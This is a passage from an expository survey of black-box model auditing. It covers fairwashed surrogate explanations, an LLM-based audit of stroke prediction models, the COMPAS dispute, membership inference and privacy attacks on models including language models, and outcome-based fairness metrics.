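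Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, automated this. Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists (chains of if-then rules) that minimise:

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × gap between groups + λK

Raising β gives more weight to making the rule list look fair and less to matching the model. Researchers trained one model to predict income from US census records and another to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data. For each model, they then looked for the most faithful rule list with at most half the model's gap in selection rates. On the census data, the rule list had a fidelity of 0.908 and a gap of 5.8 percentage points, compared with 13 for the model. A separate auditing tool ranked sex as the second most important input to the model but the least important to the rule list.

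The result was weaker for COMPAS, where the gap fell from 17 points to 8 but fidelity was only 0.748, so the rule list disagreed with the model for about a quarter of the people. Even 0.908 should be compared with the fidelity of a surrogate that gives everyone the same decision. If a model refuses 80 per cent of applicants, a surrogate that refuses everybody has a fidelity of 0.80 and no gap.

Local explanations were easier to rig. For each of 2,634 women the census model had rejected, the program found a rule list that also rejected her but showed no gap between the sexes among similar people.

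The rule lists in the 2019 study were slightly less faithful for people outside the group they were made for, which might have helped an auditor catch them. But *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that fairwashed surrogates can also justify later decisions about other people, and even the decisions of other models. An auditor could also compare fidelity between groups. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that large differences can suggest fairwashing, but that any imperfect surrogate will have some difference. The comparison would also miss the surrogate with 25 changed decisions in each group, because it is 95 per cent faithful for both men and women.

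An auditor who can run the model on real records doesn't need a surrogate to measure a gap in selection rates, because it can calculate the rates directly. Fairwashing is mainly a danger to people who receive only an explanation, such as rejected applicants. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues more broadly that developers should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes settings and instead build models that people can read. That would remove the problem, but an auditor usually has to work with the model the company has already built.

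### A blind test on 32 stroke models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries alone*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether an AI auditor can describe a model accurately, find its faults and extract new medical knowledge from it. They used data from the International Stroke Trial, which recorded 25 facts about each of 19,435 patients. They trained four kinds of model (logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network) on the patients who joined before April 1995, to predict two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months.

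They then made three faulty copies of each of the eight models. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup, such as women with a particular stroke syndrome. Another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had an implausible jump in risk, for example at a certain age. The subgroup errors and the jumps were 1.0 in log-odds, the scale on which many risk models add up their inputs. An underestimate of that size turns a 50 per cent risk into 27 per cent.

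The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which examined each of the 32 models three times. It could run calculations and query each model, but it had no access to the patients' records and wasn't told which models were faulty. Liu and Yang set the judging rules before the first run, and a program applied them.

The surrogates that GPT-6 Astra wrote had a mean R² of 0.976, against 0.959 for those an analyst fitted by a standard method. However, they had a median of 128 terms to the analyst's 42, which is too many for a clinician to take in at a glance, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra described the models more simply. Both sets of surrogates fitted the neural networks worst. Letting GPT-6 Astra see the internal weights of the two unaltered networks raised R² only from 0.947 to 0.951.

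GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Its three runs on each model always gave the same result, so counted by model it found 23 of 24 flaws (95 per cent confidence interval 80 to 99 per cent). The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the task found all 24, but they wrote it knowing what kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors, whereas GPT-6 Astra had to rely on its own knowledge of those factors.

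It also reported a great many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that the program could check, 655 (60 per cent) failed, mostly because the effect was smaller than the required 0.25 in log-odds. Liu and Yang sorted the failures after seeing the results:

| Result of the check | Reports |
|---|---|
| Passed | 434 |
| Present in the model, but too small | 412 |
| True for at least 5 per cent of patients, but not on average | 79 |
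| Not found in the model | 164 |

Nearly all the effects that were too small were steps in the two kinds of model built from decision trees, whose predictions always move in steps. Their median size was 0.15, enough to turn a 50 per cent risk into 54 per cent. So most of the failed reports described effects that existed but were trivial, though 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something the program couldn't find.

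The order of the list helped only when the model had a serious flaw. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw came first. But GPT-6 Astra also reported problems in 21 of 24 runs on the unaltered models, and in 11 of those 21 the top problem wasn't in the model. A user can't tell from the list alone whether their model has a serious flaw, but they can check each item with further queries, without patient outcomes.

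The supposed discoveries had to be checked against actual outcomes, because much of what the surrogates accurately described was noise that the models had learned. GPT-6 Astra drew 601 unexpected relationships from the unaltered models, and Liu and Yang tested them on patients who joined the trial later. Only 68 (11 per cent) held, compared with 6 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. An ordinary statistical scan of the training data produced 101 candidates, of which 28 per cent held. Among relationships that also appeared in the training data, the rates were similar, at 33 per cent for the language model and 30 per cent for the scan. After duplicates were removed, 19 of the language model's relationships survived, 16 of which the scan had also found.

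The biggest limit on the fault-finding result is that the prompt named the three kinds of problem to report, though it didn't mention that anyone had planted flaws. An auditor in practice may not know what kind of flaw to expect, and this study can't show how well GPT-6 Astra would do in that case. The flaws were also large and artificial. The study covers only one language model and one dataset. The dataset is public and well known, so GPT-6 Astra may have already known some of the trial's results.

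### Setting scores against outcomes

An auditor who has outcomes can fit a second model to them and compare it with the surrogate. Tan, Caruana and colleagues developed this method in *Distill-and-Compare* (2017) for risk scores that outsiders can't query. The method requires a dataset with each person's details, score and later outcome.

They fit a "mimic model", Ŝ, to the scores S by minimising the average of (S(x) − Ŝ(x))². Then they fit an "outcome model" to y on the same people and inputs, choosing the probabilities p(x) that maximise the average of y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x)). Both models have the same additive form:

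h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

In both the mimic and the outcome model, each h is a curve that shows how much one input adds to the risk, so the auditor can subtract the outcome model's curve from the mimic's curve for the same input. If the scores and outcomes aren't on comparable scales, the auditor has to rescale the scores before comparing the curves. Both models can also include terms for pairs of inputs.

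Suppose a surrogate fitted to a lender's scores shows self-employment adding 0.4 to the log-odds of default. If the outcome model also gives 0.4, the scores match the borrowers' record. If it gives 0.1, the lender's model penalises self-employed people by 0.3 more than their record justifies. The surrogate is the same in both cases, so an auditor without outcomes couldn't tell them apart.

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scores whose inputs were known. One published formula estimates the chance that someone stopped by New York police has a weapon, giving 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point each for two others. The mimic recovered all three weights and gave zero weight to everything else. The Chicago police scored people on their risk of being involved in a shooting. They had released 16 facts about the people they scored, and said the score used only eight. The mimic relied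 on those eight and not on the others, which included race and sex. The outcome model did use the others, so they held information about risk that the police had left out.

On COMPAS, the number of earlier offences had a similar effect in both models. But the risk scores were higher for African Americans and women, and lower for white people and men, than the recorded outcomes supported. Tan and colleagues warn that past discrimination may have affected the outcomes too, so a match between scores and outcomes wouldn't prove that the scores were fair.

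The COMPAS mimic was also inaccurate, typically missing by about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and more flexible models did no better. Adding 3,000 people to its training data barely helped, which suggests that the data lacked some of the facts behind the scores. Tan and colleagues test for missing facts by comparing the errors of the mimic and the outcome model. If a missing fact affects both the score and the outcome, the two models should tend to make their largest errors on the same people. The correlation between their errors was about 0.1 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores studied. The COMPAS correlation is weak but unlikely to be due to chance.

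### The dispute over COMPAS

The missing facts are central to a dispute over what COMPAS computes. ProPublica, which obtained the data from Broward County, Florida, fitted a regression to the scores and concluded that Black defendants got higher ones even after allowing for age, sex and criminal history. (Its comparison of error rates was a separate analysis.) Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, objected that the regression assumed that the effect of age was linear.

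The company's guide for practitioners also describes it that way. Its formula for the violence score multiplies age by a fixed negative weight and adds terms for age at first arrest, criminal history, work and education. To test the formula, Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest score at each age, reasoning that it should belong to someone with no earlier record and no other risk factors, whose score depends on age alone. If the formula were right, these scores would lie on a straight line, but they fell by about 0.2 a year up to age 22 and by only 0.025 a year after 48.

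They then subtracted this age curve from everyone's score and tried to predict the remainder, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error of their best model for the violence score only from 0.450 to 0.439. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. In the version published in 2020, they wrote more cautiously that COMPAS "does not necessarily depend on race" except through those two factors.

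The cautious wording seems right. Race improved the predictions in all eight comparisons, but only slightly, and even the best models left much of the remainder unexplained. The method also assumes that the score is a sum of separate terms and that, at most ages, the data include somebody with the lowest possible risk on everything else. Rudin and colleagues could partly check this for criminal history, but they had none of the 12 answers about work and education or the 10 about drug use. They acknowledge that they couldn't verify their reconstruction.

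They make a similar complaint about Tan and colleagues' mimic. If age correlates with answers missing from the file, a surrogate will attribute the effect of those answers to age. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, face the same problem. They found that age alone accounts for 57 per cent of the variation in violence scores, and criminal history for only about 20 per cent, but they had no data on whether defendants had jobs. They argue that this hardly matters in practice, because young people get much higher scores either way. That is a good argument about who gets high scores, but it doesn't establish how the formula uses a defendant's age.

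The company replied that the equation in its guide was a "clearly informal description" for practitioners, and that a discussion of how it transforms the variables would be out of place there. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues answered, "It is an equation!" They took the company's reply as a sign that they were right about age. The company also pointed out that it counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the link between the general score and criminal history became somewhat clearer, so the effect of criminal history may have looked weak partly because they had used the wrong count.

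None of these researchers could query COMPAS, although the company said in the same reply that agencies using it have full access to its variables and logic. An auditor working through such an agency could submit the same questionnaire with different ages and see directly how the score changes. The effect of race would be harder to measure, because the guide's formula has no term for it. The auditor would need real defendants' answers to see whether the questions about work, education and criminal history raise Black defendants' scores.

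## Membership inference and other tests of what a model leaks

A model can reveal facts about the people whose records it was trained on. Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. If a hospital trains a model to set drug doses for one disease, anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns that the neighbour probably has the disease. Security researchers call these tests attacks, even when an auditor runs them.

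### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

Membership tests work because models often fit their training records better than new ones. Let p be the probability a model gives to the outcome that occurred. If a bank's model gives a borrower a 0.95 chance of repaying, p is 0.95 if she repays and 0.05 if she defaults. The loss is ℓ = −log p, which is close to zero when the model is confident and right.

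Training lowers the loss on the training records, so the simplest test guesses that a record is a member if its loss ℓ is below some threshold τ. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) uses this rule. If τ is 0.1, the borrower who repaid counts as a member because her loss is 0.05. But she may just be an easy case, with a high income and no debts, to whom any sensible model would give a 0.95 probability of repaying, even without training on her record.

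Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a second model to recognise members. The attacker can't see which records trained the target model, so they build several imitations, called shadow models, and choose the training data for each. They run each shadow model on its own training records and on an equal number of other records. They label the first set of predictions "in" and the second "out", then train a classifier to tell them apart. To test a record, they send it to the target model and give the resulting prediction to the classifier.

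The shadow models need realistic data. Shokri and colleagues tried noisy versions of real records and records generated from population statistics. An attacker who has neither real records nor population statistics can start from a random record and keep changing it until the target model classifies it with high confidence.

Researchers tested the shadow-model attack on models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial training services, without knowing what kind of model either service produced. Half of the test records had been used in training, so guessing would be right half the time. On models that sorted shoppers by what they bought, the median precision (the share of records labelled as training data that really were) was 94 per cent for Google and 74 per cent for Amazon. On a model of Texas hospital stays, precision was above 70 per cent for half of the 100 medical procedures. That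 model classified 66 per cent of its training records correctly but only 51 per cent of new ones, a sign of overfitting, which makes membership easier to detect. According to *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, the much simpler loss threshold was surprisingly close to shadow models in accuracy.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, dealt with the problem of easy cases by asking how a model would treat this particular record with and without training on it. Their likelihood-ratio test (LiRA) trains many shadow models, half of them on data that include the record. It converts each model's p to φ = log(p/(1 − p)), because these values roughly follow a bell curve. It then calculates the mean and variance of φ for the models trained with the record (μ_in, σ²_in) and for those trained without it (μ_out, σ²_out). If N(φ; μ, σ²) is the height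 of the bell curve at φ, the test statistic for the target model is:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

Suppose the target model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the borrower's actual outcome, so φ is 2.94. If φ averages 3.0 in models trained with her record and 1.0 in models trained without it, and both variances are 1, Λ is about 6.6. The prediction is then 6.6 times as likely if her record was in the training data as if it was not. If her outcome is easy to predict even without her record, and the averages are 3.2 and 3.0, Λ is 0.97, which is almost no evidence either way. The loss threshold gives the same answer in both cases because the loss is the same.

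This version needs new shadow models for each new batch of records. In a second version, which takes less computation, the attacker trains shadow models only on other data and estimates how often a model not trained on the record would be as confident about it. In the first example, that would happen about 2.6 per cent of the time. Carlini and colleagues found that the second version detected at most a fifth fewer members at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

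### Why average accuracy misleads

A membership test's true positive rate is the share of members it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should judge tests by their true positive rate when the false positive rate is very low. They compared several tests on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. The table shows each test's accuracy when half the images were members, and its true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

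| Test | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members caught, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Members caught, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models with a classifier | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The loss threshold was right about 60 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, but it couldn't confidently identify a single member. Only 48 per cent of the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss were members, though its guesses should have been most reliable there. Its accuracy came from identifying non-members, which made up all of the 1 per cent of images with the highest loss. An older test by Long and others was right only 53.5 per cent of the time but identified 2.2 per cent of members, because it made confident guesses only about unusual images.

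Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical tests. One always identifies a particular 0.1 per cent of users and guesses at random about the rest, while the other has a 50.05 per cent chance of being right about each user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously threatens anyone's privacy.

How much a positive result means also depends on how likely membership was beforehand. If π is that prior probability, then:

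P(member | flagged) = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

If half of the records under test are members, a record flagged by a test with a true positive rate of 2 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent has a 67 per cent chance of being a member. If only 1 record in 100 is a member, the chance falls to 2 per cent. With that same share of members, a record flagged by the likelihood-ratio test on CIFAR-10 has a 46 per cent chance of being a member. At a stricter threshold, the likelihood-ratio test caught 2.2 per cent of members with a false positive rate of 0.001 per cent, which would raise the chance to 96 per cent.

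### Measuring a leak or making an accusation

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes between owners who run membership tests to check a model's privacy before releasing it and people who use such tests to make claims about someone else's model. The two uses may involve identical calculations, but they require very different evidence.

An auditor with the training inputs knows which records are members. They can run the test on the training and validation records and count how many of each it flags. If the developer split the records at random, the two sets should differ only by chance, so the counts give fair estimates of the true and false positive rates. The auditor needs many non-members, because even if the test flags none of 3,000, the false positive rate could still be about 0.1 per cent.

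An outsider without the training inputs can send the same queries but can't check whether the resulting guesses about which records were in the training data are correct. The seven-level scheme therefore lists membership inference under input access, although security researchers call it a black-box attack.

Input access as the scheme defines it isn't quite enough for the three tests above, because they use the outcome, y, to calculate the loss or choose a classifier. Without outcomes, an auditor could use the model's confidence in its own prediction instead, but that is probably a weaker signal. With outcomes, an auditor can also do a quick check without shadow models, by dividing the model's average loss on new records by its average loss on training records. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the success of the likelihood-ratio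 test closely tracks this ratio. If the bank's model has an average loss of 0.40 on validation records and 0.10 on training records, the ratio of 4 is a warning sign.

### Tests on language models

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The right answers are already in the text, so an auditor can calculate a loss for every token without separate data on outcomes. The usual measure of a membership test is its AUC, which here is the chance that the test scores a random member above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.

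By 2024 several papers had reported an AUC of about 0.8 on language models, but many of these results came from flawed comparisons. Researchers rarely knew what was in the training data, so they used texts from before a model's cut-off date as members and later texts as non-members. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how to tell the two groups apart without querying any model. One dataset, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia pages on events from before 2017 as members and pages from after January 2023 as non-members. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the best published test caught 43.2 per cent of members, looking for dates in the text caught 52.3 per cent, and a classifier based on which words appeared caught 94.7 per cent.

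Das and colleagues beat the published results on all eight datasets they examined, though only narrowly on some. Even research articles written a month apart differed noticeably. Those from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a file name linked to a conference deadline that month. When *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) used members and non-members from the same source, the tests barely beat guessing. *FiMMIA* (2025) still found severe differences between members and non-members in most of the recent text and image benchmarks it checked.

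The 2024 results left open whether the tests were too weak or whether language models leak little about membership. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried the likelihood-ratio test at a scale earlier researchers considered too expensive. They trained over 4,000 GPT-2-style models, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They drew each training set as a random half of a larger pool, which removed the systematic differences between members and non-members that had spoiled earlier comparisons.

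With 128 shadow models and a single pass through a training set of typical size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Larger models weren't consistently more vulnerable. Repeating the training data mattered more than model size, and ten passes raised one model's AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. So language models leak membership, but only modestly under ordinary training conditions. The models tested are far smaller than today's commercial ones, and nobody outside the developers could afford to repeat the experiment on those.

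Hayes and colleagues also examined the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to be in one model's training data. Of these, 713 were members, in a pool where half the texts were members. If only 1 text in 100 were a member, between 2 and 3 per cent of the texts above the same cut-off would be members. The researchers then tried to make the model reproduce the 713 texts. Even for the easiest, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of getting the next 50 tokens. The test can therefore identify training texts that the model is very unlikely to reproduce in any one attempt.

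Results are stronger for fine-tuned models, which a developer has trained further on a smaller, often private dataset. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares each token's loss under the fine-tuned model with its loss under the original. Earlier tests averaged the difference over the whole text, so a few specialist terms could dominate the result, because fine-tuning makes such terms much easier to predict in every text on the subject, including texts outside the training data. The new test slides a short window along the text and counts the windows in which the fine-tuned model has the lower loss. Each window counts equally, so extreme values matter less.

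The test achieved an average AUC of 0.839 across eleven datasets, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier method. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it caught 14.6 per cent of members, up from 5.2 per cent. However, if only 1 in 100 of the texts tested were members, a flagged text would have just a 13 per cent chance of being one. The test also needs both models' loss on each token of a chosen text, which an ordinary chat window doesn't provide.

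Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pop Quiz Attack*, test for membership using only the model's answers. They had GPT-4 write four multiple-choice questions about each record, and treated a record as a member if the target model got at least two right. They report an average AUC of 0.873 on six models, including GPT-4o, that they had fine-tuned. The two-answer threshold is lenient, because with four options per question a model that guessed at random would pass 26 per cent of the time. A model may also have learned the facts in a record from another source, so passing the quiz doesn't prove that the record was in its training data.

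*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests a model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, without querying the model. Companies often publish their tokenizers so that customers can check their bills. A tokenizer's vocabulary contains strings that were common in its own training data. OpenAI's, for example, includes "davidjl", which comes from a Reddit user's data. The researchers trained shadow tokenizers with and without a given dataset, then checked whether the target tokenizer's vocabulary contained the strings that only that dataset would have added. Their best AUC against a tokenizer with 200,000 tokens was 0.771. The method works on whole datasets, and better on large ones, so it is of little use for checking whether a single document was in the training data.

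### Correcting an unfair comparison

*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) treats membership like a medical treatment. Y(1) is a record's membership score if the developer trains on it, and Y(0) is its score if not. Nobody can observe both for the same model, but an auditor can estimate the average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

The most reliable way to measure what a model leaks about a record is to retrain the model many times, deciding at random each time whether to include the record, as in a clinical trial. Training once and deciding at random which of many records to include takes less computation. The records can then affect one another's scores, because they all shape the same model, but Even and colleagues prove that the estimate remains reliable if no single record changes the model much. If the model is already trained, an auditor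 can only compare records known to be in the training data with records known not to be, and the two groups' scores may differ for reasons other than membership.

For that last case, Even and colleagues give more weight to non-members that resemble members. They train a classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that a record like x is a member, and weight each non-member by π(x)/(1 − π(x)). In one experiment, 90 per cent of members and 10 per cent of non-members were clean images, and the rest were noisy. If the two groups are the same size, a clean non-member gets a weight of 9 and a noisy one a weight of 1/9, which gives the weighted non-members the same mix of clean and noisy images as the members.

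The correction cut the AUC in that experiment from about 0.72 to 0.63, close to the 0.65 from a fair comparison. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small language model on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration and used titles from the second Trump administration as non-members. The correction lowered the AUC from above 0.95 to about 0.6, which matched the result with held-out Biden-era titles as non-members. On a larger model, Pythia-12B, the correction removed most of the apparent leak for research papers and computer code.

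The method works only if each kind of member has some counterpart among the non-members. If every member mentions events from before 2017 and no non-member does, reweighting can't make the two groups comparable. The method also produces an average over many records, which is what an auditor needs to measure a leak but doesn't show that a company used any particular record.

*Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (Baidoo and Diboo, 2026) calls for a standard benchmark to replace reliance on accuracy and AUC. Baidoo and Diboo are right that a test with a good AUC can produce mostly false alarms when members are rare, which follows from the base-rate formula. But they ran no new experiments, and their case rests mainly on four earlier studies. They also wrongly say that Hayes and colleagues chose members and non-members after training, when the random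 split came before it.

### Can a test prove that a company used someone's data?

Suppose an author wants to convince a judge that a company trained its model on her article. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that an ordinary membership test can't do this. She would have to show that the result would be very unlikely if the company hadn't used the article. In symbols, if T(f, x) is the test statistic for model f and article x, and S is the range of values that counts as a positive result, she needs a small value for:

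FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S | f trained without x]

To estimate that, she would have to retrain the company's model many times without her article. She doesn't know the rest of the training data or the training method, and couldn't afford the retraining if she did.

Measuring false positives on other articles doesn't solve the problem, because the rate for her article may be different. Suppose that half of all training runs without her article happened to produce a model with a very low loss on it, while the loss on every other article stayed high. The test would never flag the other articles, so the measured false positive rate would be zero, even though the rate for her article was one half.

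A writer testing whether a model was trained on her published article could compare the probabilities the model assigns to the article and to her unpublished drafts, but publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia entries would assign a much higher probability to the Harry Potter version of the book than to the Leo Osborne version, even if the developer had removed every extract of the novels from the training data.

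Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often flag records that were not in the training data but closely resemble one that was. They describe how a company accused by an outside auditor of using sensitive data could discredit the auditor in court by showing how often the test makes this mistake. The test may show that the model has memorised something about a kind of record without showing which records of that kind were in the training data.

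Zhang and colleagues propose planting a random record before publication. An author makes a list 𝒳 of, say, 1,000 meaningless strings, draws one at random, and hides it in the code of her web page. Later, she calculates the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the company didn't train on the page, its model doesn't depend on her draw, so the planted string is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking. The chance that it comes in the top k is therefore at most k/|𝒳|. With 1,000 strings, if she treats a place in the top ten as evidence of training, her false positive rate is at most 1 per cent. She doesn't need to know anything about the training data or retrain a model.

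The proof works only if she draws the string at random and it is too dull for anyone to copy or discuss. She would probably also want an independent witness to record the list and the draw, because a judge might otherwise suspect she picked the string afterwards. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) develops this idea into a framework for producing court evidence, using planted text that human readers shouldn't notice.

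None of this helps with articles already in a training set. A company might also strip out hidden code, and a model may not memorise a string that appears only once. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) varied how often planted records appeared in a model's training data. The AUC of a loss-based test was 0.49 when the records didn't appear and 0.78 when they appeared ten times. A low ranking is therefore weak evidence that the company didn't use the page.

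Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. A publisher can watermark its text by using a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into two lists, then slightly favouring words from one list. A model trained on enough of that text will tend to favour the same words. Alternatively, an author can get the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt, which would almost never happen by chance. Extraction is persuasive when it works, but extracting any of the 713 members that Hayes and colleagues identified would have required an enormous number of attempts.

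### Auditing differential privacy

Planted records can also test a developer's promise of privacy. A developer can limit leaks by training with differential privacy, usually by adding random noise during training so that no single record affects the model much. The promise has two parameters, ε and δ, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. For any two datasets that differ by one record, the probability that training produces a model with any given feature can differ by a factor of at most e^ε, plus δ. Every membership test must then satisfy:

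TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

An auditor can use this limit to check a developer's claim about ε. Suppose the developer claims that ε is 1 and δ is negligible. If that is true, no test with a false positive rate of 1 per cent should identify more than 2.7 per cent of members. If the auditor's test identifies 10 per cent at the same false positive rate, ε must be at least ln(10), or about 2.3, and the claim is false unless sampling error explains the excess. A test that stays within the limit doesn't confirm the claim, because a better test might exceed it.

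The promise covers every possible record, so auditors plant records that the model is especially likely to memorise. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) did this in a single training run on CIFAR-10. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the test detected only 5 per cent of ordinary images, no better than chance, so an auditor who had planted only those would have reported no leak. It detected an average of 31 per cent of specially designed images, and 17 per cent in the worst of 15 runs.

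A careless auditor can also wrongly accuse a developer. Even and colleagues trained a model with differential privacy, then compared records from its training data with unused records from a different population. The test appeared to exceed the theoretical limit on membership inference, but the result fell within that limit once they corrected for the difference between the groups. Planting records during training requires the developer's cooperation, which goes beyond black-box, input or outcome access.

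### Property inference and model inversion

Property inference is an attempt to learn a fact about the training data as a whole. Carlini and colleagues mention a classifier trained on logs from computers that mined bitcoin, from which an attacker could learn whether the computers had security patches for two well-known flaws. A rival might want to know what share of a bank's past borrowers were self-employed. It could train shadow models on data with many self-employed people and others on data with few, then see which group the bank's model resembles. The rival would need to query the bank's model and have realistic data of its own. An auditor with the training inputs can count the self-employed borrowers and so check whether a rival's guess would be right.

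Model inversion works back from a model's predictions to facts about its inputs. Suppose an outsider with query access knows that a bank's model gave an applicant a score of 0.81, and knows everything on her form except whether she has missed a payment. The outsider queries the model twice and gets 0.88 without a missed payment and 0.81 with one, so the applicant has probably missed one. In another form of inversion, the attacker reconstructs what a typical member of a class looks like, such as the average face that a face-recognition model links to a name. An auditor needs the true records to check the results. The seven-level scheme lists inversion under outcome access, perhaps because attackers often use a person's known outcome as a clue.

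Shokri and colleagues object that some inversion reveals nothing specific to the training data. Suppose a medical model has learned that a visible trait goes with a genetic risk. Anyone who sees the trait can then infer the risk, even for people whose records the developer never had. Removing one patient's record wouldn't protect her, because the link holds for the whole population. Likewise, the two queries would expose the bank applicant's missed payment whether or not her record was in the training data.

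*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes attribute inference, which fills in a missing fact about a person, as an attempt to recover part of a training record. Shokri and colleagues' objection suggests a way to test this. The auditor hides the same fact in training records and in comparable records the model was not trained on, then runs the attack on both. If the attack guesses correctly for 78 per cent of members and 75 per cent of non-members, only the 3-point difference is evidence of a leak from the training data. Differential privacy could shrink that difference, but the attack would still be right about roughly three-quarters of people, including those who never gave the bank their data.

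## Comparing predictions with actual outcomes

An auditor who knows what happened to the people in a file can check whether the model was right about them. The lender's model approves 360 of 600 applicants from group A and 160 of 400 from group B, but those figures can't show whether it turns away good borrowers. Suppose the lender had once made loans to all 1,000 people as an experiment, so the auditor knows who repaid. (Few lenders do this.)

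In group A, 420 people repaid, and the model would have approved 336 of them, a true positive rate of 80 per cent. It would also have approved 24 of the 180 who defaulted, a false positive rate of 13 per cent. Of the 160 people it approves in group B, 150 repaid. How well it treats group B depends on how many of the other 240 would have repaid, and the table gives two possibilities. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, and the positive predictive value is the share of approved people who repaid.

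| | Group A | Group B, if 200 of 400 repay | Group B, if 280 of 400 repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers approved | 336 | 150 | 150 |
| Good borrowers refused | 84 | 50 | 130 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 85% | 65% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 75% | 54% |
| False positive rate | 13% | 5% | 8% |
| Positive predictive value | 93% | 94% | 94% |

The model makes identical predictions for group B in both cases, so an auditor with only the training inputs can't tell them apart. If p is the share of a group who repay, the rates are linked by:

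selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

The auditor can calculate the left-hand side by running the model, and for group B it is 40 per cent. But the three quantities on the right all depend on who repaid, and many combinations of them give 40 per cent. Without outcomes, accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

To compare two groups, Koshiyama and colleagues suggest the average odds difference:

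AOD = ½ × [(FPR_A − FPR_B) + (TPR_A − TPR_B)]

In the lending example, the average odds difference is about 7 percentage points if 200 people in group B repay and 16 points if 280 do. However, the gaps for good and bad borrowers can cancel out. If the approval rate for good borrowers were 10 points higher in group A than in group B, and the rate for bad borrowers were 10 points lower, the average would be zero even though the model was clearly better at judging group A. An auditor should therefore report both gaps as well as their average.

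An auditor can test the scores themselves by checking whether they are calibrated. A model is calibrated if about 80 per cent of the people it gives a 0.80 chance of repaying do repay, and the share who repay also matches every other score. For each group, the auditor sorts people into bands by score and compares each band's average score with the share who repaid. A model can be calibrated without helping the lender choose between people. For example, if it gave all 600 people in group A a score of 0.70, it would be perfectly calibrated for that group, because 420 of them repaid, but it wouldn't distinguish those likely to repay from the rest.

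### ProPublica's test of COMPAS

The best-known audit based on outcomes is ProPublica's 2016 analysis of the COMPAS reoffending scores, described in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Through a public records request, the journalists got the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial. They matched names and dates of birth to about 80,000 criminal records from the county court's website, and added jail and prison records. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong.

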